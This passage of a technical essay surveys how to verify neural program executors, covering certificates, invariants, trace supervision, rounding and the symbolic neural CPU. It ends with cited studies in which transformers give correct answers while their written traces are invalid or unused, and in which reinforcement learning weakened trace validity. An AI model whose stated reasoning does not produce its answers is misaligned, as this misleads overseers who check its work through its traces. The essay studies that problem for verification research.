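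Quirke and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on data with extra examples of rare combinations, and most of their addition networks reached more than 99.999% accuracy. That is much better, but it is still an average over test questions, so a user whose work involved many long carries would need separate evidence for those cases.

Checking every run covers rare inputs as well as common ones. McConnell and colleagues add that ordinary testing works only on inputs with known answers, whereas a program that supplies evidence with each answer can be tested on any input, even while in use. But passing the check shows only that one run was correct. If a run fails, the check can stop the executor but can't supply the right answer.

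How soon a check catches a mistake depends on what the executor reports. A priority queue is a store that returns its smallest item on request. Suppose it holds 3, 5 and 8 and wrongly returns 5. A simple checker that doesn't search the store can't detect the error yet, but it can record that every remaining item should be at least 5. It then detects the error when the 3 comes out. McConnell and colleagues describe a checker of this kind that adds only a small, constant amount of work per operation on average. They also prove that a checker that catches every error immediately must do about as much work as the queue itself.

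An ordered dictionary can also return the position where a new item belongs in the sorted order, which lets a checker catch errors immediately with a constant amount of work. The checker keeps its own sorted list and compares the new item with the two neighbors of the returned position. The dictionary still has to find that position, which is the harder part. If an executor's actions are hard to undo, it may therefore be worth making each step output more than the action requires.

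### Certificates and invariants

Comparing every step with the reference program usually means running that program, which could have produced the answer without the neural executor. Sometimes another check takes less computation. A certifying algorithm produces an answer together with a certificate, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to verify. A separate program, the checker, receives the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them.

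The greatest common divisor is a good example. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both 330 and 126 by repeated division, and reaches 6 after seven divisions. An extended version also returns the multipliers −8 and 21, for which

−8 × 330 + 21 × 126 = 6.

Any number that divides both 330 and 126 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The checker only has to confirm that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. It doesn't need any of the seven divisions.

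A sorted list is almost its own certificate. Checking that 20 numbers are in order takes 19 comparisons, while the NPI's version of bubble sort makes 380. The checker must also confirm that these are the original numbers, which is harder. McConnell and colleagues say that the most efficient general way to do this is to sort both lists, but they also describe a shortcut from the computer scientist Gerhard Goos. If a program can only change the array by calling a trusted routine that swaps two entries, the array always contains the original numbers. The NPI's bubble sort changes its array only by swapping, so if the swap routine is correct, 19 comparisons are enough to verify the result.

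"The array contains the original numbers" is an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout a run. Addition has one too. After k columns, the last k digits of the output plus the carry times 10^k should equal the sum of the last k digits of the two inputs. For 96 + 125, the first column gives an output of 1 and a carry of 1, and 1 + 10 = 6 + 5. After two columns, 21 + 100 = 96 + 25. An inspector can check this after each column and ignore the pointer moves in between. The check takes about as much arithmetic as adding the numbers again, but it allows different ways of working.

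Some quick checks catch only certain errors. Casting out nines replaces each number with its repeated digit sum, which keeps only its remainder on division by 9. For 96 + 125 = 221, the digit sums are 6, 8 and 5, and 6 + 8 = 14 reduces to 5, so the answer passes. The wrong answer 212 passes too, because it differs from 221 by 9. Checking remainders on division by 7 would catch this error. McConnell and colleagues show, for multiplication, that a wrong answer is very likely to fail if the divisor is chosen at random from a large enough set of primes.

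A certificate lets users trust the checker instead of the program that produced the answer, and the checker is usually much smaller. LEDA's program for finding the largest matching in a network (the largest set of connections that share no endpoints) has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The developers thought their checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. But an attempt to formally verify the matching checker showed that it never checked whether the connections in the answer belonged to the network (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, 2019). *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) therefore adds a formal proof that the checker accepts an answer only with a valid certificate.

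Researchers have applied the same idea to execution traces that take too much computation to check directly. *iSMC* (2026) presents a tool for verifying systems in which one program, the prover, must prove to another, the verifier, that a trace satisfies a set of assertions. The verifier can't check the original claims because the polynomials expressing them may be exponentially large. Over several rounds, the two programs replace those claims with simpler ones, until only claims about single variables and constants remain.

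### Errors that cancel

Suppose an executor adding 96 and 125 makes two mistakes. In the ones column, it writes a carry of 0 instead of 1. In the tens column, it then reads 9, 2 and 0, which should give an output digit of 1, but it writes 2. The second mistake offsets the first, so the final answer is still the correct sum, 221.

| Column | Digits and carry on the pad | Executor writes | Recorded trace has | Reference would write on this pad |
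|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6, 5, no carry | 1, carry 0 | 1, carry 1 | 1, carry 1 |
| Tens | 9, 2, carry 0 | 2, carry 1 | 2, carry 1 | 1, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, carry 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Checking only the answer would pass this run. Comparing the run with the recorded trace finds the wrong carry but misses the 2 in the tens column, which matches the trace but is wrong for the digits on the executor's pad. Running the reference program on the executor's own pad at each step finds both mistakes.

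Trace agreement can therefore mean two things after a run departs from the correct trace, and anyone reporting a score should say which one it measures. The choice does not affect the induction, which already fails at the wrong carry. The column invariant also fails there, since 1 + 0 is not 11.

### Two methods with the same output

Selection sort finds the smallest number in an array, swaps it into first place, and repeats this for the remaining places. On [9, 2, 5], it swaps 9 with 2 and then 9 with 5. Bubble sort makes the same swaps on this array, so a reader could not tell the two methods apart from a log that recorded only changes to the array. Their comparisons differ, though, because selection sort compares 2 with 5 before swapping anything, while bubble sort swaps 9 with 2 first and then compares 9 with 5. On [9, 5, 2], the swaps differ too, since bubble sort needs three and selection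 sort needs one.

A certificate can establish that an answer is correct without showing which method produced it. That is enough if the user only needs a sorted array, so the sorting check rightly accepts both methods. To check a claim that the executor performs bubble sort, the inspector has to compare the steps, and the log has to include the comparisons.

### Several valid orders, one recorded

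Some tasks allow more than one correct sequence of steps. The NPI's traces always record LSHIFT's four pointer moves in the same order: first input, second input, carry, output. All 24 possible orders leave the pointers in the same places. An executor that moved the carry pointer first and kept the others in order would match the recorded trace at only one of the four positions. Trace supervision would count the other three moves as errors and train the network to avoid them.

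In topological sort, even correct answers can differ. The task is to list the points of a network so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* trains one executor on a single trace from a network with five points and the arrows 1→2, 1→5, 2→4, 2→5 and 3→5. This network has seven valid lists, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, but the reference program produces only one.

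An inspector can insist on the recorded order, which keeps the comparison exact and is reasonable when the order is part of the procedure, but this rejects some correct runs. Accepting any step from a permitted set is more flexible, but someone has to define that set correctly for every situation. Silva includes alternative instruction sequences for the same task in some datasets, which covers only the alternatives somebody thought to generate. The inspector could also compare the environment only at certain points, such as the end of each LSHIFT, but would then catch a wrong move only at the next such point. For topological sort, checking the finished list against the five arrows accepts all seven answers and no others, provided the list contains each point exactly once.

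The inspector also has to decide whether program calls count as steps. The recursive and non-recursive versions of topological sort make the same low-level moves and writes and differ only in which programs call which, so a log of low-level actions would be identical for both. But each call resets the hidden state, so the choice of calls can affect whether the controller handles the next input correctly.

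## Supervising the chosen operation as well as the values

Different operations can produce the same value, so a log of stored values may not be enough to identify which operations an executor performed. Silva trains the symbolic neural CPU, presented in July 2026, on traces that label the operation at each step and record the resulting values. In *Training Neural Machines with Trace-Based Supervision* (2018), Mirman, Dimitrov and colleagues had already found that partial traces improved training and generalization in two earlier designs, one of which also chose among fixed modules.

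### Registers, instructions and the operation gate

The executor's environment is a set of registers, the small stores where a processor keeps the values it is working on. Each register holds a row of numbers between 0 and 1. In the main experiments each row has 16 numbers, so Silva calls this version 16-wide. These are separate numbers, not the bits of one integer.

An instruction is a tuple (o, i, j, d), where o is the operation, i and j are the two source registers and d is the destination. For example, (ADD, 2, 5, 7) adds registers 2 and 5 and stores the result in register 7. There are eight operations, and each works on one pair of numbers at a time. These are the results for u = 0.5 from the first source and v = 0.3 from the second:

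| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AND | u × v | 0.15 |
| OR | the larger of u and v | 0.5 |
| XOR | the difference between u and v, ignoring its sign | 0.2 |
| ADD | u + v, at most 1 | 0.8 |
| SUB | u − v, at least 0 | 0.2 |
| SHL (shift left) | 2u, at most 1 | 1.0 |
| SHR (shift right) | u / 2 | 0.25 |
| MUL | u × v | 0.15 |

The names come from real processors, but the formulas are continuous substitutes for the real operations. AND and MUL have the same formula.

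The executor handles each instruction as follows:

1. It reads the two source registers that the instruction specifies.
2. The controller, a recurrent network somewhat simpler than an LSTM, updates its hidden state from the instruction and from a small memory like a Neural Turing Machine's.
3. A two-layer network called the router receives the two source registers, a vector computed from the hidden state, and the label of the operation. It produces a probability for each of the eight operations.
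4. Fixed code computes the results of all eight operations.
5. During training, the executor blends these results in proportion to their probabilities. During testing, it uses only the result of the most probable operation.
6. The executor writes the result to the destination register and copies every other register unchanged.

Silva calls the router's choice the operation gate. Blending serves the same purpose as a soft read. Choosing a single operation during testing keeps the log exact, as the NPI's program lookup does.

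Yandex Research's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* page summarizes a similar design by Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova, presented at ICML 2025. Their model separates discrete and continuous data, restricts execution to combinations of a finite set of predefined states, and is trained on the algorithm's state transitions.

### Why the values alone are not enough

Training minimizes a loss with three main parts:

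L = L_final + 0.5 × L_trace + L_gate.

L_final is the average difference between the executor's final registers and those of the reference program. L_trace is the same average over every step of the run. L_gate is the average of −log π(o), where π(o) is the probability the router assigns to the labeled operation. Two other terms, each with a weight of 0.001, discourage evenly spread probabilities and abrupt changes from one step to the next.

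Without L_gate, blending would let the network produce correct values from the wrong operations. In the table above, OR gives 0.5, and so does an equal blend of ADD and XOR, (0.8 + 0.2) / 2. This works for any two numbers that add up to at most 1, because their sum plus their difference is twice the larger number. A network could therefore match OR's values throughout training without giving OR any probability. In testing, it would have to use ADD or XOR alone, and would usually get the wrong value.

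To measure the effect of gate supervision, Silva trained the same network with the weight of L_gate set to zero. On 200-instruction programs, this network chose the labeled operation at 74.5% of steps, with an average error of 0.041 in the final registers and 0.049 over the whole trace. With gate supervision, it chose the labeled operation at every step and both errors were zero. According to Silva, blends kept the register errors low while the sequence of operations drifted from the reference.

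Some of the wrong choices may have been harmless. MUL and AND produce the same register values here, so without gate labels the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If the eight operations were equally common, choosing MUL every time the label was AND would reduce gate agreement by 12.5 percentage points, about half the shortfall. The register errors show that at least some of the other mistakes mattered.

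### Destination error and preservation error

An executor can get a register value wrong by writing the wrong result or by changing a register it should have left alone. Silva therefore divides the trace error into destination error, which is the average error in the register that the current instruction writes to, and preservation error, which is the average error in all the other registers.

Suppose each of eight registers holds one number. If the executor writes a result that is wrong by 0.08 and leaves the other registers correct, the destination error is 0.08, the preservation error is 0, and the average error over all eight registers is 0.01. If every register is wrong by 0.01, the overall average is also 0.01, but the destination and preservation errors are both 0.01. A network that predicts all the registers at once could make the second kind of error by spreading small corrections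 across them.

The symbolic neural CPU can't disturb registers other than the destination, because step 6 copies them, but it can still have a preservation error, because Silva compares each register with the reference program's version of it. In the first example, suppose the next instruction writes a correct value to a different register. The register that is wrong by 0.08 is no longer the destination, so the preservation error rises to 0.08 / 7, or about 0.011, even though the executor copied that register exactly. To check preservation alone, an inspector should compare each register with its own value one step earlier.

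### Replay at matched precision

Processors store numbers with limited precision. Silva simulates this in some models by rounding each result to 8 bits before writing it, which leaves 256 possible values about 0.004 apart. An executor that rounds will soon produce different values from a reference program that does not, even if it chooses every operation correctly.

A coarser grid makes this easier to see. Suppose that the executor rounds to the nearest tenth and that registers A and B hold 0.9 and 0.3:

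| Instruction | Reference without rounding | Executor with rounding | Reference with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply A by B, store in C | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Double C, store in D | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Double D, store in E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The executor's results differ from the unrounded reference by 0.03 and then by 0.06. The difference disappears at the last step because results can't exceed 1. The executor's results match a reference that rounds in the same way at every step.

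Silva calls this second comparison a matched replay. It separates two sources of error:

|executor − unrounded reference| ≤ |executor − rounded reference| + |rounded reference − unrounded reference|.

If the first term on the right is zero, the whole gap comes from rounding. The replay runs without the executor's outputs, but it uses the same eight formulas and rounding rule, so it can't reveal a mistake in the formulas or the rule.

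Work on neural network verification also supports checking at the precision used in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about a network with unlimited precision need not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. With floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals, results can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detected such differences and behaved differently on particular computers, and every verifier they tested missed this. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses evenly spaced values, as a promising alternative because its rounding error is bounded. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also recommends either modeling floating-point arithmetic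 correctly or using quantized networks, which store numbers at low precision.

Silva's executor only partly follows this advice. It rounds the values it writes, but the controller and router still use floating-point numbers. If two operations had nearly equal scores, the executor might choose a different one on another computer.

Rounding also affects training, because small changes to a number usually leave its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Silva did not add the usual workaround, which treats rounding as if it had a useful gradient. Once rounding is switched on, the register losses can therefore do little to train the router, and nearly all of its training signal presumably comes from the gate labels.

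### Results on long programs

The main 16-wide models trained on 3,000 synthetic programs of 10 to 60 instructions. Without rounding, the final registers matched the reference exactly at every length Silva tested, up to 1,000 instructions. These are the results for the primary 8-bit model, measured against the unrounded reference:

| Instructions | Average error in final registers | Programs with every final value within 0.01 | Gate agreement |
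|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0020 | 74.2% | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.0044 | 62.1% | 1.000 |
| 200 | 0.0038 | 56.3% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.0023 | 71.1% | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 69.9% | 1.000 |

Gate agreement measures whether the executor chooses the operation recorded in the trace. The register error doesn't keep growing with the number of instructions. At 1,000 instructions, it is only slightly larger than the greatest error a single rounding can cause, about 0.002.

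Silva reports the matched replay for five sets of programs, covering familiar and new types of task at familiar and new lengths. The average error ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0060 against the unrounded reference and was zero against the matched replay in all five sets. On new tasks at new lengths, only 52% of programs passed the 0.01 test against the unrounded reference, while all of them matched the replay. Nearly half of those results would still be too inaccurate for someone who needed the unrounded answer, but the replay shows that the chosen operations did not cause the errors.

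Silva trained four 8-bit models in all, with different random seeds or training schedules, and two were less reliable than the primary model. The four models' combined gate agreement was 100% up to 700 instructions, but those two lowered it to as little as 98.7% on longer programs. If all four counted equally, the two would have averaged about 26 wrong choices of operation per 1,000 steps at that low point. ADD was the only operation affected. A single wrong choice breaks the induction from correct steps to a correct result, so the primary model's perfect score can't be taken as typical of the training method.

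A wider version, with 32 numbers per register and no rounding, failed more clearly. It trained on programs of at most 40 instructions and was exact on programs of up to 400, so testing it at ten times the training length would not have revealed the failure. On longer programs, the average error first exceeded 0.001 at about step 494, whether the program had 500 instructions or 1,000. After 1,000 instructions, the average error in the final registers was between 0.04 and 0.05, and gate agreement had fallen to 0.968.

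The wrong choices were mostly on MUL and SHR, which the router got right only 64.0% and 66.5% of the time in 1,000-instruction programs. Fixed code does all the arithmetic and these formulas have no carries, so difficult arithmetic can't be the cause, even though Silva describes the operations that fail first as carry- and shift-heavy. The router also had the correct label in its input at every step. Its only inputs that could change during a run were the hidden state, the memory and the register values. The failure began at the same step in programs of different lengths, so the hidden state or the memory seems the likelier cause, though Silva's experiments don't separate them.

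Silva then retrained the 32-wide model several times, changing one setting at a time:

| Longest training program | Passes through the data | Memory slots | Exact up to | Average final error at 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 256 | 520 | 0.0127 |
| 80 | 15 | 256 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 160 | 15 | 256 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 128 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 512 | 700 | 0.0009 |
| 40 | 45 | 256 | 520 | 0.0702 |

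Silva concludes that the length of the training programs sets the limit, not the width of the registers. Both models trained on longer programs were exact throughout, which supports this conclusion. But one of the models trained on 40-instruction programs was also exact, and each row reports a single training run. Silva acknowledges that results with the shorter programs seem to depend on the random seed. Training for three times as long made the errors worse.

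### What the router has to learn

In the main tests, the router receives the correct operation as part of its input and has to choose the same operation, which a single line of ordinary code could do perfectly. The instruction also specifies the source and destination registers, and fixed code reads them, does the arithmetic and writes the result. By contrast, an NPI adding a column of digits receives only the digits and the current program, and has to work out which digit to write and whether to carry.

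Because the executor and the reference program share the same arithmetic, choosing the right operation every time guarantees the right registers, so exact registers and perfect gate agreement are not separate achievements. The same is true of the matched replay, which also shares the executor's rounding. Silva says that gate agreement in these tests measures whether the executor carries out the instruction it receives, not whether it can discover an operation it has not been told to perform.

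Comparisons between architectures also suggest that the task is easy. Six other versions, including one without memory and others with quite different controllers, made no errors on 200-instruction programs. When Silva added noise to the inputs, the final register error rose to between 0.007 and 0.008, but the choice of operation hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the operation's label was still in the input. In another test, some programs had equivalents that reached the same final registers using less simulated energy. The executor used 38.6% less energy than the standard programs required, but Silva's description indicates that it was given the lowest-energy version as its program, so this does not show that it could find the savings itself.

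The scratchpad baseline had a harder task. It was a transformer that received the same instructions and initial registers but had to predict the register values directly, without the operation gate, write mask or fixed arithmetic. On 200-instruction programs, its average error was 0.059 in the final registers and 0.091 over the whole trace. It had 438,784 adjustable weights, compared with 160,860 in the main model. Because the baseline lacked all three parts, the comparison can't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that much of the main model's accuracy comes from the parts that Silva did not leave to learning.

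Fixing the arithmetic clearly helps an inspector, because the label ADD always refers to the same formula. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite arrangement in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. In their image experiments, people supplied the correct program, but each operation was a learned module. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. In one example, a basic network gave the right answer even though its "find" module missed a dog, because that module had taken over part of the selection.

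Correct programs and correct final answers were therefore not enough to make the modules do what their names suggested. Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful by also training them on labeled intermediate outputs, with little loss of accuracy. It also helped to use a simpler counting module that had no access to the image features and so could not do the other modules' work. When operations are learned, an inspector needs evidence about the values they produce as well as their names.

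Even with fixed arithmetic, the operation names in Silva's log can be unreliable. On programs of 900 instructions or more, the unrounded 16-wide model's gate agreement fell to about 96%, although its registers stayed exactly right. Silva suggests that the model sometimes chose a different operation with the same output. AND and MUL give the same output on any input. Other pairs agree only in special cases. SUB and XOR, for example, agree when no number in the first register is smaller than its counterpart in the second.

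An inspector who compared only registers would pass these runs, although about one logged operation in 25 was wrong. The mistake is harmless within the simulation if the formulas are identical, but it would produce wrong results on a real processor. There, 6 AND 3 is 2, because AND works on binary digits, whereas 6 × 3 is 18. Anyone transferring the executor's choices to real hardware would need to compare the operations as well as the registers.

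### Hiding the operation

Silva's memory tasks remove the operation's label from the input but leave the register numbers visible. They include copying a value after a delay, following a chain of pointers and reversing a sequence with a stack. Unlike the main experiments, these tasks test whether the executor can work out which operation each step requires.

The results are much worse. On new types of task at new lengths, the average errors in the final registers were:

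| Model | Average final error |
|---|---|
| Main model | 0.343 |
| Without memory | 0.364 |
| With a memory for register values | 0.301 |
| With that memory and 8-bit rounding | 0.243 |

For comparison, if the correct values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25. The values in these tasks may be distributed differently, but even the best model was probably not much better than a constant guess. The value memory helped with stacks, where the executor repeatedly stores and retrieves items, but long reversals remained difficult for every version.

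Silva also shows a much better run, in which the best of these models followed a chain of pointers for 40 steps and chose the wrong operation only once. Silva selected this run from several candidates partly for its high gate agreement, so it isn't typical.

The poor averages may be partly due to missing information. The network receives the initial registers and the instructions with their operations hidden, but not the reference program's later registers. Two unfamiliar tasks could use the same registers in the same order but require different operations, and no executor could then get both right from that information. AND and MUL also have indistinguishable effects. Silva describes the unfamiliar tasks as underconstrained, which means the low scores don't measure how much a better network could learn, but they do show that the near-perfect results of the main experiments depend on the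 executor being given the operations.

Choosing whole instructions is also difficult. In a separate experiment, a controller received the current registers and a set of target values, and had to select instructions to reach them. It succeeded 11.7% of the time. When Silva trained and tested it with ordinary heuristics that narrowed its options to at most 512 instructions per step, success rose to 34.8%.

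In a last experiment, Silva applied similar ideas to RV32I, the basic integer instruction set of the RISC-V family of processors. A separate network predicted control decisions, such as whether a program should jump to another instruction or load a value from memory. On programs longer than those in training, it got every decision right in 79.8% of steps but only 1.8% of whole programs. Silva then added inputs computed by ordinary code, including whether the condition for a jump was true and whether a memory address was out of range. These inputs almost give the network the correct decisions, and its accuracy on the longer programs rose to 99.2% of steps and 69.2% of whole programs.

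## Whether the recorded steps produce the answer

A step is faithful if changing it would change the answer in the way the procedure implies. A step that causes the answer and one that merely accompanies it look the same in a log, so telling them apart requires intervening in the run.

Only ACT calls change an NPI's scratch pad, so replaying the logged ACT calls on a fresh pad, without the network, would produce the same result, whether or not it was correct. The replay would not show why the controller chose each action. When ADD1 writes a 1 for 6 + 5, for example, the controller also receives the value under the output pointer, which addition doesn't need. The controller may have learned to depend on that value, and the log would look the same whether or not it had.

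A transformer that writes its trace as text is not guaranteed to derive its answer from that trace. It produces one token (a word, number or symbol) at a time, and its attention mechanism lets each token depend on all the earlier ones. The answer may therefore come from the original problem, the trace or both. The transformer also computes vectors of numbers, called activations, at every token, and later tokens can use these. In principle, it could work out the answer in its activations while writing trace tokens that have no bearing on it.

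A model trained on correct traces can still reach its answers by these other routes. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, recorded the execution of Python programs with a debugger and used a language model to turn the traces into prose for training. In a sample of 200, another model judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for reasoning written by a teacher model without traces. The gain in correctness doesn't show that the answers depended on the steps.

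### Erasing a carry

The direct way to find out whether a step matters is to change it during a run. When an NPI adds 96 and 125, the ones column leaves a 1 in the carry row of the tens column. Suppose an experimenter pauses the run before the tens column, erases that 1 so that the cell looks as if nothing had been carried, and lets the run continue:

| Column | Executor that reads the carry row | Executor that carries the digit elsewhere |
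|---|---|---|
| Ones (before the edit) | 6 + 5 = 11, writes 1 | 6 + 5 = 11, writes 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 2 = 11, writes 1 | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, writes 2 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 1 = 2, writes 2 | 1 + 1 = 2, writes 2 |
| Answer | 211 | 221 |

The answer 211 is the wrong sum but the right result for the edited pad. It would show that the tens digit depended on the written carry in this run, but not that the controller reads the carry row in every column of every sum. Other edits would cover more cases. Erasing only the carry in the hundreds column should give 121, and adding a false carry to the tens column of 92 + 123 should change the answer from 215 to 225.

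If the executor still answers 221, it didn't need the written carry. It must have had the carry from somewhere else, such as its hidden state, but the test doesn't show where. The executor may still use the carry row when it's available. If it has two copies of the carry and can use either one, erasing the written copy won't change the answer, even if the executor normally uses that copy.

A change to exactly 211 is much stronger evidence than a change to any other number. The edit leaves the carry cell empty just after a carry, which never happens in a correct trace, so an executor might fail simply because the situation is unfamiliar. The experimenter should therefore work out the expected answer beforehand.

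The NPI's design already implies an answer of 211. ADD1 starts every call with a hidden state of zeros and, in the recorded traces, with the same default arguments. Once the carry is gone, ADD1 receives exactly the same input as in the tens column of 92 + 123, so it must take the same actions and write a 1. The result could differ only if ADD called a different program or passed unusual arguments, and a complete log would show either. This constraint would not apply to an executor that ran the whole sum without resetting its hidden state.

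### Edited carries in language models

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran a similar test on multiplication. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication with every digit and carry. They then changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a digit of 1 and a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the product changed from 59451 to 59471. This is correct given the edit, since 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 puts a 7 in the tens column.

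Other edits failed, most often because the model had learned a shortcut for easy multiplications, such as those by 0 or 1. In one example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was computing 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the product didn't, apparently because the model copied 7967 from the question. In an unedited run, those digit-by-digit steps would all be correct but would still contribute nothing to the product.

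*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows how a second copy of a carry can mislead an experimenter. Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model that explains its additions in prose, and blocked its attention to particular statements. Blocking a statement that applied a carry, such as one adding 2, 4 and a carried 1, changed the corresponding digit little more often than blocking a random statement. However, the statement before it usually mentions the carry too, and when Dalton blocked both, the digit changed significantly more often than with a random pair. The cause is uncertain, because blocking both also disrupted other digits and the model's ability to finish.

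### Transformers trained on search traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied transformers trained on traces of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The transformers had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. A\* keeps an open list of cells to explore. Each cell's score is the number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* then explores the cell with the lowest score.

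The reference program prints a "create" line when it adds a cell to the open list and a "close" line when it explores that cell. When it adds a cell at (5, 2) that is one step from the start and an estimated three from the goal, it prints "create 5 2 c1 c3". The path comes after the trace.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and path. One model trained on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. A checking program replayed each generated trace and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall, closed a cell that was not on the open list, or led to a different path from the one the model gave. They don't list closing cells in the wrong order as an error, so a trace could apparently pass without matching A\* step by step. They accepted any legal path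 to the goal, even if it was not the shortest.

On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the Wilson model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The random-wall model found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. For a second training run of the random-wall model, the reported valid-trace figure is 58.9%. That may be a share of all mazes rather than of correct paths, because the run's trace figures are always just below its accuracy figures. If so, about 91% of the run's correct paths came with a valid trace.

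Validity fell on longer problems. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. That share fell to 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The model solved 16.2% of the 500 longest mazes, so the 51.8% figure is based on about 81 paths.

A correct path is therefore weak evidence of a correct trace, especially on long problems. But an invalid trace may still have produced the path, because one illegal step in a dead end invalidates the whole trace without affecting the path. In about 8% of the Wilson model's responses across five kinds of maze, every search step was legal but the trace led to a different path from the one the model then wrote. This is stronger evidence that the recorded steps don't always produce the answer, since in those responses the model did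 not get its path by following the trace to its conclusion.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then kept the mazes and their correct paths but gave each maze the trace of a different one. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they solved many mazes. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on new mazes of the training kind, and on cave-like grids that none of the models had trained on:

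| Training mazes | Training traces | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The swapped traces could not have supplied the routes, because they described other mazes. Even so, the Wilson model that wrote them did far better than the one that wrote no trace. The cause is unclear, but part of the reason may be that writing more tokens gives a transformer more computation before it answers. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

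This proves that a transformer can write a well-formed trace without using it as a record of the search when producing its answer. It doesn't prove that the models trained on correct traces ignored theirs. The swapped models had to learn not to rely on the content of their traces, whereas that content could have helped the other models. Testing whether they used it would require the equivalent of erasing a carry, such as altering a "close" line and checking whether the path changed. Valmeekam and colleagues did not run that test.

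They did show that later training can weaken the link between correct answers and valid traces. They trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying the correct steps. The accuracy of the random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model also became more accurate, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces. Anyone who uses trace supervision to make an executor checkable would therefore need to recheck the traces after any further training.

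The results also differed in a larger model already trained on general text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written in structured English. On a different kind of maze with long corridors, it found 78.2% of paths after training without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. After training with correct traces, all of its correct paths had valid traces. On the caves, however, the model did best without any traces. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their main findings, but the benefit of correct traces over swapped ones in the long-corridor mazes fits poorly with the idea that the content of a trace doesn't matter. They acknowledge that Qwen3 may have seen maze problems before, which could explain why it did so well without traces.

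### The same tests on school mathematics

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on computer-generated word problems. Every quantity in these problems has a known definition, so a program can check each line of the working. The team, which included two researchers from the maze study, trained transformers with 124 million weights from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations.

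When training used correct traces, 0.5% of right answers to 15-operation problems had invalid traces. At 23 operations, the share was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376 right answers. The checker could not read nearly half of those 750 traces because they were malformed. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantities. Some of these substitutions were probably harmless, since the checker rejects a wrong quantity even if it has the same value as the right one.

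Swapped traces did not help here. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model with swapped traces had little ability to solve 15-operation problems. The result may differ from the one for mazes because a path is a long list of moves that a model can fit to the walls one at a time, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number that depends on a chain of other numbers.

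The last row shows that a trace can fail every check and still be useful. The researchers scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences into one unreadable block, so no generated trace passed, but the block in each training example still contained the right names and values. Validity is therefore a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness, whether a trace passes or fails. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments don't measure whether the traces faithfully record the computation.

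Researchers can control all of the training data when they train small models from scratch on one artificial task. Experiments on these models can show what is possible, but not how often large language models produce answers without relying on their own traces.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

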